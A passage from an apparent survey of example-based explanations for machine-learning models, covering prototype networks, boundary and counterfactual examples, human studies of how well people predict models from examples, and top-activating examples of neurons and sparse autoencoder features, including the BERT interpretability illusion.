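where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best patch scored 3.95 for the head of that species and 1.45 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network then computes a total for each species as a weighted sum of all the similarity scores. At the start of training, prototypes of the species itself have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of −0.5.

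Training moves the network's prototypes closer to patches from their own species and away from patches of other species. The network then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that a developer can show it as a picture. Because training penalises resemblance to other species, a prototype may be a part that distinguishes the species rather than one that most of its members share.

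ProtoPNet adds up many similarities, so its boundary doesn't simply run halfway between the closest prototypes. Its explanations show only the prototypes with the highest scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use an invented network for penguins to show why this can mislead:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 |
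|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In both images, the highest-scoring prototype is the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. For image 1, the totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses royal. For image 2, they are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it chooses emperor. An explanation that shows only the top prototype is the same for both images, although they are on opposite sides of the boundary.

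Adding the neck patch to the explanation of image 1 would guarantee the decision. Since the neck patch has the second-highest score, 3, no remaining prototype can score above 3. In the worst case, the emperor's beak and the belly would each score 3 and the royal's crest 0, and royal would still win by 95 to 81.

Soria and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to count how many of a real network's top prototypes are needed to guarantee its prediction. They trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets. The average was 8.8 prototypes for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars, 77.7 for pets and 239 for birds. For six of the seven datasets, the ten highest-scoring prototypes were usually not enough. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones (141 compared with 12 for cars).

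Such a guarantee has to hold for every combination of scores that the shown prototypes allow, including combinations that no real photograph would produce. The large numbers mean that the top ten prototypes rarely determine which side of the boundary a photograph is on, but photographs with the same top ten may still usually get the same prediction.

### Similarity inside the network

Someone who knew all the prototypes and weights would still have to judge distances as the network does. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, object that patches that are similar inside a network can look different to people, and vice versa. They showed both cases in ProtoPNets trained on the same bird dataset.

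In one experiment, researchers took photographs in which a network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They changed some of the pixels by at most 3% of their range, too little for people to notice. The network then matched the head prototype to a different place, such as the bird's stomach, sometimes with a higher score than before. It still predicted the correct species, so checking the prediction would not have revealed the problem with the explanation.

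File compression is more common in practice than deliberately designed noise. In another experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if a developer collected photographs from different sources. They then gave the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph. The two looked almost the same to people, but the similarity scores were much lower for the uncompressed version. The network had apparently learned to use traces of the compression, and the explanation gave no sign of this.

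If a model partly uses image compression to decide the species, a person who looks only at beaks and wings can't work out where the model's boundary lies. Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but accept that prototype networks usually give explanations people can understand. They also found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

### Later prototype networks

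Researchers have since changed most parts of ProtoPNet. ProtoPool lowers the score of prototypes that match the whole image equally well, since these often represent background. TesNet compares the directions of vectors instead of the distances between them. PIP-Net divides a fixed total of similarity among the prototypes for each patch, and each class depends on only a few prototypes, none with a negative weight. Other networks give every prototype a spread as well as a centre. The person in the example with two normally distributed classes didn't know the spread.

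Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extended the earlier method to these designs and compared them on the bird dataset:

| Network | Accuracy | Top prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Network whose prototypes have a spread | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

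PIP-Net needed far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet with almost the same accuracy, but 18 is still a lot to compare with every photograph. Comparing the two models this way also doesn't answer Hoffmann and colleagues' objection, because it doesn't test whether people see the same similarities as the network.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures how closely the prototypes its network selects resemble the input, and reports an average improvement of 17% over the best earlier method across five datasets. The researchers used two automatic measures of visual similarity because they considered a large study with people impractical, but these measures agree only imperfectly with human judgement.

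People may also not know which part of a picture a prototype refers to. *ProtoMask* (2025) divides images into regions and matches each prototype to one of them, although errors in the division can affect the result. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) generates prototype images for an existing classifier without using any of its data. It rearranges the classifier's internal channels without changing its predictions, then searches for images that activate one channel as exclusively as possible. These images may make a concept clearer, but because the method looks for the purest cases, they are unlikely to show how weak or mixed a case the classifier would still accept.

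Like ProtoPNet, *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) matches each prototype to a training patch and calculates the prediction as a weighted sum of similarities. But some networks don't use their prototypes to make predictions. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes one that compares images with prototypes only during training and then discards them. Pictures of those prototypes wouldn't show any step in the finished model's decisions.

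### Examples from near the boundary

Examples just either side of a boundary show its location much better than central examples do. In the example with two normal classes, an item at 2.7 that the model assigns to A and one at 2.9 that it assigns to B narrow the location of the boundary between them to an interval 0.2 wide. A developer can find such a pair by testing the midpoint between 0 and 10, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. After ten tests, the remaining interval is about 0.01 wide. But this search would never find the other boundary, at −5.3. When items have many features, the boundary is a surface, and each pair shows only a small part of it.

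Such examples can explain a single decision. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, argued that a known case between the new one and the boundary can be a more convincing explanation than the most similar case. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, illustrate this with a person whom a friend considers too drunk to drive. The friend could mention somebody similar who had drunk less and was still over the legal limit, so this person almost certainly is too.

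According to Cummins and Bridge, an expert in Doyle and colleagues' study preferred the case nearer the boundary to the most similar case in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the most similar case was identical to the new one. However, the method required specialists to specify how useful each feature's values were for explaining each outcome.

Cummins and Bridge found a simpler method. It first looks for the case most similar to the new one that has the opposite outcome, just across the boundary. Then, from the cases with the same outcome as the new one, it picks the one most similar to that opposite case. They tested it on data from 127 people in Dublin pubs, including their weight, what they had drunk and a breathalyser result. Thirty staff and students compared explanations from several methods; 27 preferred this one to the older method, and two preferred the older one.

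All the methods in that experiment were designed to find cases near the boundary, so the experiment doesn't show that such cases are better than ordinary ones. More than half of the participants had already heard about the idea. Participants only said which explanation convinced them more, not where they thought the boundary was. Cummins and Bridge suggest that people who saw enough of these explanations could learn how each feature affects the outcome, but they didn't test this.

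### Implausible and atypical examples

Cummins and Bridge warn that many cases near the boundary contain wrong measurements or labels, and methods for cleaning data often delete them for that reason. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues point out a related problem with explaining a prediction by the training items that influenced it most. Mislabelled and ambiguous items help shape the boundary, so they tend to appear as explanations for almost any prediction.

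The most influential items can also be nearly identical. In one of Nematov and colleagues' examples, a classifier marks a text message about a "secret admirer" as spam, and the four most influential training messages are almost copies of it. Their own method also shows legitimate messages that support the decision by contrast, such as one from someone who has a date on Sunday. Both kinds of message are about dating, but only the spam asks the recipient to call a number. Readers learn more about the classifier from this contrast than from another near-copy, although the two messages are still far apart.

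If no real items are close to the boundary, a developer can create a counterfactual by altering an item until the model's decision changes. For an item at 0 in the example with two normal classes, the nearest counterfactual is just above 2.8. It marks the boundary precisely but is a poor example of either class, because fewer than 1% of B's items are below 2.8 and about 0.2% of A's are above it.

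With more features, a counterfactual may be impossible as well as rare. Karolczak and Stefanowski give the example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. Newer methods avoid this by looking for counterfactuals in regions with plenty of real data. But a more plausible counterfactual usually shows less about the boundary. A value of 7 is common in class B, but if the classifier assigns 0 to A and 7 to B, the boundary could be anywhere between them.

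People asked to create their own counterfactuals seem to prefer plausible ones. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues in which people changed misclassified images to explain the errors. They often made larger changes than necessary, and the resulting images were closer to typical members of the class.

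Typical examples can also be better than the most similar ones for spotting a model's mistakes. Ford and Keane asked 98 people to judge a classifier's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants didn't know. Next to each digit, participants saw three examples from the predicted class. One group saw the examples most similar to the digit being judged, and the other saw examples closer to the class average. The second group rated wrong labels as less correct (2.49 compared with 2.83 on a scale from 1 to 5) and rated correct labels almost the same as the first group did. The most similar digits may share whatever misled the classifier, whereas a typical digit makes it easier to see how the new digit differs from the class. But the task was to judge whether a label was right, which a person can do without knowing where the model's boundary lies.

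### What software professionals want from boundary examples

Software testers also use examples to study boundaries. They look for pairs of similar inputs that a program treats differently, because faults often occur at boundaries. For example, a program that checks email addresses may accept an address with one dot in the middle of the name but reject the same address with two dots in a row.

Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals to rate short explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote for 20 such pairs, and interviewed six of the professionals. The programs checked email addresses, created dates, formatted file sizes and calculated body mass index. About 64% of the ratings were positive and 17% negative. Even so, the interviewees wanted more pairs from around the same boundary, to see how the behaviour changed, and a clear description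 of what happens on each side.

Some participants objected to unrealistic examples, such as a person who was 20 centimetres tall or weighed nothing. They also noticed when an explanation was wrong. According to one explanation, moving from the year 199 to 200 added a digit to the output, but both years appeared with four digits. Participants rated this explanation as much less useful. One participant worried that explanations could lead people to consider only the boundaries described in them.

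The study measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they could predict the programs' behaviour afterwards. Its programs also follow documented rules, such as the standard for email addresses. A neural network's boundary usually follows no such rules, so people would probably need even more examples to understand it.

### What prototypes can still check

Prototypes can be useful even if they don't show where the boundary is. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that checking a model involves three separate questions: which features it uses, where its decisions change, and whether there are enough real data to support those decisions. They leave the second question to counterfactuals. Measures of feature importance answer the first, and prototypes answer the third because they show combinations of features that really occur together.

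On this view, it is not a flaw that prototypes leave the boundary open. A counterfactual can mark the boundary exactly but lie where there are no data, and a list of important features doesn't show where the data are either. Karolczak and Stefanowski add that when an item is far from every prototype, the model may be guessing. But they acknowledge that the benefits they expect for people's understanding remain largely unproven in high-pressure practical settings.

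Their defence applies only to prototypes that someone has chosen because they are common, not to rare items that happen to have high confidence.

Distance from a prototype can also mislead a person who doesn't know how widely each class spreads. With prototypes at 0 for class A and 10 for class B, items at −6 and 16 are both 6 units from the nearest prototype, so a warning based on distance alone would treat them as equally unfamiliar. But the item at 16 is only two standard deviations from the centre of class B, where such values are fairly ordinary. The item at −6 is six standard deviations from the centre of class A and more than five from that of B. Items like it are about 190,000 times rarer than items at 16, yet the classifier is 94% confident that it belongs to B.

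## How well people predict a model after seeing examples

Since about 2019, researchers have tested example-based explanations on several thousand people. A direct test of the typicality reading would show one group a cluster's highest-scoring items and another group a random sample of the cluster, then compare how well each group predicts the model's treatment of ordinary and borderline members. No published experiment seems to do all of this. Two experiments on units in image models come closest, because people had to predict activations from top-ranked images. Most of the others use examples that explain a single decision, so they provide only indirect evidence.

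### What the studies measure

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf. Someone who expected that label has predicted the model's output, and someone who sees the label and rejects it has noticed an error. A person who says they would rely on the classifier has expressed trust, whether or not the classifier deserves it.

Researchers call the ability to predict a model's output simulatability. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests explanations of a bird classifier. It scores simulatability separately from the ability to name the bird, because a participant may recognise the species without foreseeing that the model will get it wrong.

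Results can depend heavily on what people are asked to guess. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people saw prototypes from a ProtoPNet and guessed which of ten classes they came from, and they were right 98% of the time. In *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025), people who had to say which of two bird species a ProtoPNet had chosen were right only 51.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because bird species are harder to tell apart than everyday objects. But people can also do the first task without knowing anything about the model, for example by recognising a wheel as part of a car.

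Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants, which is cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make predictions without using the explanations, so their scores don't show what a person would conclude. All the experiments below use human participants.

### Predicting which images activate a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and colleagues showed people real images that strongly activate a unit in an image network, then asked them which of two new images activated it more. People were right 92% of the time, and did worse when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit. The researchers had designed the task to make people perform as well as possible.

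In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well more than 1,900 online workers could predict the behavior of 767 units from nine image models. Workers saw the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the examples were real images, they were right about 80% of the time. Newer and larger models were no easier to predict than one from almost a decade earlier.

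In this version of the task, the two new images also came from the extremes of the ranking. A worker could succeed by noticing that one looked like the top images and the other like the bottom ones. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also tested pairs with less extreme activations, to see whether people understood the unit more generally. They report that interpretability then "breaks down dramatically".

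This is the best direct evidence that what people learn from top-ranked examples applies mainly to the top of the ranking. But some of the drop is unavoidable, because two images with similar activations are hard to tell apart even for someone who understands the unit. The experiment compared only real and synthetic images from the extremes, so measuring how much of the drop came from the choice of examples would require another group that had seen a random sample of activating images.

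People also seem to learn less about which part of an image matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and Borowski (2021) asked people which of two covered patches would change a unit's activation more, for example a patch over a dog's head. People who had seen synthetic images that activate the unit were right 68% of the time, and people who had seen none were right 60% of the time. The synthetic images gave no clear advantage over simpler alternatives.

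### Predicting a classifier's decision

EPIC explains an existing image classifier by finding the five training images that most strongly activate each of the network's internal channels. For each prediction, it shows the images for the channels that contributed most.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues showed people a photograph and the explanations for the model's two leading classes, then asked which class the model had chosen. They used two datasets, with 60 people for each. Participants were right 56.8% of the time for photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, and 55.0% of the time for birds. Both results are statistically better than the 50% expected from guessing, but only slightly. For other prototype methods, the paper lists results on birds between 51.5% and 67.9%.

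Borycki and colleagues used a different question to test ProDG, a later method that generates its prototypes. They showed people two explanations, one from the classes the model had activated most and one from random classes, and asked which better matched the photograph. People can answer this by comparing pictures, so the results are weaker evidence of whether they could predict the model.

Tasks with different numbers of options are easier to compare after a correction for guessing:

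$$\text{score above guessing} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

If people either know an answer or guess at random, this is the share of questions they know.

| What people predicted | Accuracy | Chance | Score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two extreme images activates a unit more (2020) | 92% | 50% | 84% |
| The same, for nine models (2023) | About 80% | 50% | 60% |
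| Which covered patch matters more to a unit (2021) | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| Which of two leading classes a model chose, ImageNet (2025) | 56.8% | 50% | 14% |
| Which of two leading classes a model chose, birds (2025) | 55.0% | 50% | 10% |

People did best when they had to tell the top of a ranking from the bottom, and worst when they had to choose between the model's two leading candidates, where the location of the boundary matters most. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but this pattern fits what examples can be expected to show.

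Only one of these studies compares selected examples with random ones. In *ProtoTEx* (2022), people saw five training examples and predicted a text classifier's decision. They were right 50% of the time with examples that the classifier had relied on and 43.3% with random examples. This difference isn't clear evidence that selected examples help, because people could also answer that they didn't know, and they did so in 23.3% of cases with random examples and 8% with selected ones.

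Leaving out those answers reverses the order. People who committed to a prediction were right about 56% of the time with random examples (43.3 out of 76.7) and 54% with selected ones (50 out of 92). This two-point difference is too small to show that random examples are better. The selected examples made people more willing to predict but apparently no more accurate, as would be expected if well-chosen examples feel more informative than they are.

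### Expecting the model to agree

Yang and colleagues found that, without an explanation, people mostly assume a classifier will give the answer they would give themselves. The researchers call this belief projection.

Their experiment chose examples by Bayesian Teaching, which applies the earlier model of a helpful teacher to a simulated learner:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{examples} \mid y, x) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(y \mid x, \text{examples})$$

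where $x$ is the new image and $y$ is the label the classifier gives it. In one trial, the classifier mistook a barn for a flagpole. Participants saw the photograph, two training images of barns and two of flagpoles, with maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier. They then predicted whether it would say "barn" or "flagpole".

| Share of predictions that were right | No explanation | Examples and maps |
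|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Explanations made people better at predicting errors and slightly worse at predicting correct answers. The overall improvement depends on the study's mix of trials, which included twice as many errors as correct answers. If the classifier were wrong a fifth of the time and people predicted each type of trial as well as they did in the study, they would be right 74.7% of the time without explanations and 71.9% with them. Explanations would improve predictions overall only if the classifier were wrong on more than about 36% of images.

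The maps helped people foresee the classifier's errors, but the examples don't seem to have done so. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between all the conditions with examples and all those without, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Examples that the method rated as helpful worked better than a mixed set, but only when the classifier was right. Examples in general were most useful for unfamiliar categories.

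The researchers drew the mixed sets evenly from the whole range of predicted helpfulness, so some of them were misleading. Although the study calls these sets "random", they weren't random samples of a class. The comparison shows that the choice of examples matters, but it doesn't show whether typical examples work better than a representative sample.

People might also overestimate what they learn from top-ranked items because of belief projection. Someone who sees five clear photographs of barns that fit their own idea of a barn is likely to conclude that the model's barn cluster matches that idea, even for unusual barns. Only an example that the model groups differently than they would could correct them.

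Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023) chose examples to help people predict a model's labels in *I-CEE*. They first taught 100 people to distinguish two groups of images, but the model sorted the same images into four classes. The participants then saw 20 images with the model's label and a map. Bayesian Teaching selected the images for half of the participants, and the other half saw images on which they were likely to disagree with the model. Everyone then predicted the model's label for 15 new images.

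The examples aimed at people's likely mistakes improved accuracy by 11.5% for road signs but made no overall difference for birds. On the six bird photographs that the model got wrong, people were right 46.3% of the time with these examples and 40.3% with Bayesian Teaching. Rong and colleagues attribute the road-sign result to Bayesian Teaching choosing examples that showed the important features of only two of the four classes. If they are right, its examples failed in coverage, the third step of the inference.

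### Accepting wrong predictions

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a system that gave advice on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow its advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. The examples concerned individual decisions, so the study doesn't show what people would conclude about a whole cluster.

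*HIVE* (2021) reports 19 studies with 50 online workers each. The studies covered heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation.

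Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues later used a similar task for EPIC. If explanations helped people notice errors, they would accept far more right predictions than wrong ones:

| Explanation | Right predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
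| One type of heatmap, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 8.4 |
| EPIC, birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −9.5 |

In every row, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. With EPIC's top-activating images of birds, they accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Perhaps the model usually confused similar species, whose top images would look enough like the photograph to convince a non-expert. ProtoPNet did better, but people still accepted about half of its errors.

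In another task, HIVE showed people four predictions at once and asked which was right, because people who see a single explanation may look for reasons to agree with it. For photographs that the networks had classified correctly, people chose the right answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%, so these results are 39% and 12% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. People could get some information from the prototypes, but not enough to rely on.

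Participants also rated how similar the prototypes were to the matching parts of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06, and for ProtoPNet there was no significant relationship. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' objection that the similarities prototype networks compute differ from the ones people see.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. It argues that HIVE hides the similarity scores and divides the prototypes by class, although many of the networks don't work that way, and that people's ratings of vague qualities vary too much. HIVE simplified the explanations because participants in pilot studies found the full ones overwhelming. For ProtoTree, participants saw the network's earlier decisions and made only the last two of up to ten themselves.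 The results may underestimate what a patient expert could learn from the complete explanation, though an ordinary user probably wouldn't read it.

### When examples help people notice errors

Examples have also worked well in some experiments. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they made predictions with the help of a model. The study used two kinds of explanation, one that listed how much each feature contributed and one that showed two similar training cases with the model's prediction and the true answer.

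The lists of features made people rely too much on wrong predictions. The examples reduced this problem, and people who used them did better than people alone or the model alone. The sample was small, and an unusually high share of the participants (42%) considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI.

Unlike an ordinary list of top-ranked items, these examples included the true answers, so a person could see if the model had been wrong about a similar case. Even so, Chen, Liao and colleagues describe mixed results in earlier research. In one study, examples were worse than lists of features at helping people decide when to rely on a model. In others, they were better at revealing errors, usually because people noticed that a new case didn't look like the examples.

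Ford and Keane's experiment on Kannada digits fits this explanation. Half of the 36 labels were wrong. People who saw examples close to the class average judged 70% of the labels correctly and 17% incorrectly, compared with 65% and 21% for those who saw the most similar digits. The first group was also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7.

This experiment is among the clearest evidence in favour of typical examples. The researchers chose the examples for being central, not for a high confidence score, so participants were right to read them as typical. However, the experiment had no group that saw random or boundary examples.

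Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested prototypes in a racing game. To explain a program that drives a car, they showed 25 people one typical scene for each action, such as accelerating or braking. Another 25 people were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 new situations.

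In ten situations from the standard game, the car drove safely and both groups gave similar ratings. The other ten contained new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in them. The group with prototypes expected these failures more often, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety. Since both groups rated the familiar scenes similarly, the prototypes hadn't simply made people more pessimistic overall.

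But the car failed in all ten of the unfamiliar situations, so people could have answered well by assuming it would fail wherever a scene looked different from the prototypes. A few unfamiliar scenes that the car handled safely would have tested that assumption. The result supports Karolczak and Stefanowski's view that prototypes can warn people when a model has little relevant data, but it doesn't show that people learned where the car's behaviour changes.

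### Trust and the feeling of understanding

Examples can improve people's opinion of a model without improving their predictions of its behaviour. In the QuickDraw experiment, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook compared two kinds of explanation for users whose drawings the network hadn't recognised. Normative explanations showed drawings of the intended object, and comparative explanations showed similar drawings from other classes.

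Users who saw normative explanations felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable, even though the network had just failed. Comparative explanations didn't always improve users' opinions, possibly because they revealed the network's limitations. If so, comparative explanations may have been more informative, since they showed what the network confuses with the intended object. The study measured users' perceptions of their own understanding and the system's capability, but it doesn't establish whether either group could predict the network better, so it tests the typicality reading only indirectly.

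HIVE provides some evidence that people overestimate their understanding. Participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it. When the researchers told them how well they had done, the rating fell to 3.5. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. Participants valued the explanations despite their modest results. They would choose a model without explanations only if it were about 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk tasks, and about 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

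Trust also depends on which cases a person sees. Leemann, Rong and colleagues showed 320 people a model's explanations for either ambiguous or unambiguous cases in *Caution to the Exemplars* (2023). A case was unambiguous if human raters agreed on the correct label. Unambiguous cases increased trust when the explanations were plausible. When the explanations were highly implausible, unambiguous cases made this easier to see and reduced trust. The strength of these effects differed between images and tabular data.

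The study concerns people who audit a model by looking at a few of its decisions, so it doesn't test what they believe about a cluster. But a list of the most confident predictions probably contains mostly clear cases. An auditor who sees only clear cases may trust the model more than they would after seeing its decisions on difficult ones, even if every explanation they read is correct.

Ford and Keane's participants noticed more errors with central examples, but they reported about the same trust and satisfaction as the other group and found the explanations no more helpful. It may be good that their trust didn't rise, since half of the model's labels they saw were wrong. But a developer who chooses between explanations by asking users which they prefer could easily miss the more useful one.

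In the interviews for *EUCA*, most participants didn't realise that examples explicitly called typical could reveal problems with the model or its data. One person who was worried about bias in a health application said a typical case similar to their own would reassure them that the model worked for their group. A single case can't show that, because the model may still treat other members of the group differently.

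Some participants wanted to see unusual cases instead, mainly for safety reasons. One wanted to know how a self-driving car behaves at night and in different weather, and pointed out that similar and typical examples didn't show this. So people can notice what a set of examples leaves out, at least when they know enough about the subject to name a missing case.

People may find it harder to predict a model when an explanation of it seems easy to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people four kinds of explanation and tested whether they recognised what each one left out. People drew the most unsupported conclusions from the kinds they understood best, such as lists of important features, and those who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident. None of the four kinds consisted of prototypes or top-ranked examples, so this evidence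 is indirect, but it is relevant because examples are popular for being understandable to almost anyone.

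## Top-activating examples of neurons and features

Unlike a classifier's classes, which have names such as "wolf", the units inside a network are unlabeled, so researchers have to work out what the inputs that activate a unit have in common. They usually start with the inputs that activate it most.

The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and at certain angles (recounted in Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, 2019). Machine-learning researchers similarly run many images through a network and look at those that activate a unit most, often the top nine. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine may come from only one of several kinds of image that activate the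 unit.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers first applied this method to neurons, the basic elements of a network. Many neurons in language models are active in quite unrelated contexts, which makes them hard to label. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal state into a larger number of cleaner units. Suppose that $z$ is the list of numbers with which a language model represents one token (a word or part of a word) at some layer. The autoencoder computes

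$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot z + b_i)$$

for each of its units, which researchers call features, and then rebuilds the original list from them:

$$z \approx c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ determine which internal states activate it, $d_i$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and $c$ is a constant. Training keeps the reconstruction close to $z$ and almost all activations at zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used autoencoders with up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

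A text belongs to a feature's cluster if the feature's activation on that text is positive. The activation is a projection with negative values set to zero, so the top examples are the cluster's extremes.

### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that top-activating examples can badly mislead researchers about neurons. They studied the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels.

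The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, which made the neuron look easy to interpret at first. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with dates, including one about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

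To find out how common this was, the researchers had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, and others contained those that most activated a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons.

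| Ten sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that particular neuron for a concept. The patterns also changed from one collection to another, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

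Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's representation of it, so the collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space.

Another cause is that sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things. Suppose each sentence has two coordinates and a neuron's activation depends only on the first. Quora questions about songs might lie around (0.9, 0.8) and Wikipedia sentences with dates around (0.9, −0.8). Both groups activate the neuron equally and can reach the top of their own collection's list. Each list then looks uniform because its sentences are neighbours, although the coordinate that separates songs from dates has no effect on the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that top sentences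 with a pattern resembled each other's near neighbours more than top sentences without one. But the overlap was only 0.026 compared with 0.010, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is hard to say how much this cause explains.

The last cause is the annotators themselves. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But these outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of the questions.

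Some of BERT's neurons do track the same thing in all four collections, but a list of ten sentences from one collection doesn't show which ones. The researchers tested this by checking whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, where chance would produce about 1.7%, and for 1.9% in all four collections at once, where chance would produce almost none.

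### Several kinds of image in one neuron

A unit can respond to very different inputs even within a single dataset. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of an image classifier's "grocery store" neuron, which has to respond to rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The "movie theater" neuron likewise responds to both rows of seats and a building at night.

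To show all these kinds, the researchers took about 1,300 training images of a class and recorded the network's internal activations for each one. They reduced these activations to two dimensions, divided the images into ten groups, and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group. Starting from each average, they generated an image that strongly activated the neuron. The ten results for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and green ones still on the plant.

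Neurons in the middle of the network, which have no class name, also responded to several kinds of images. For these neurons, the researchers used the 1,000 most activating images out of 50,000 instead of the top nine. They report that neurons in later layers respond to more varied images than those in early layers. However, the researchers have to choose the number of groups, so ten generated images don't prove that there are ten distinct kinds.

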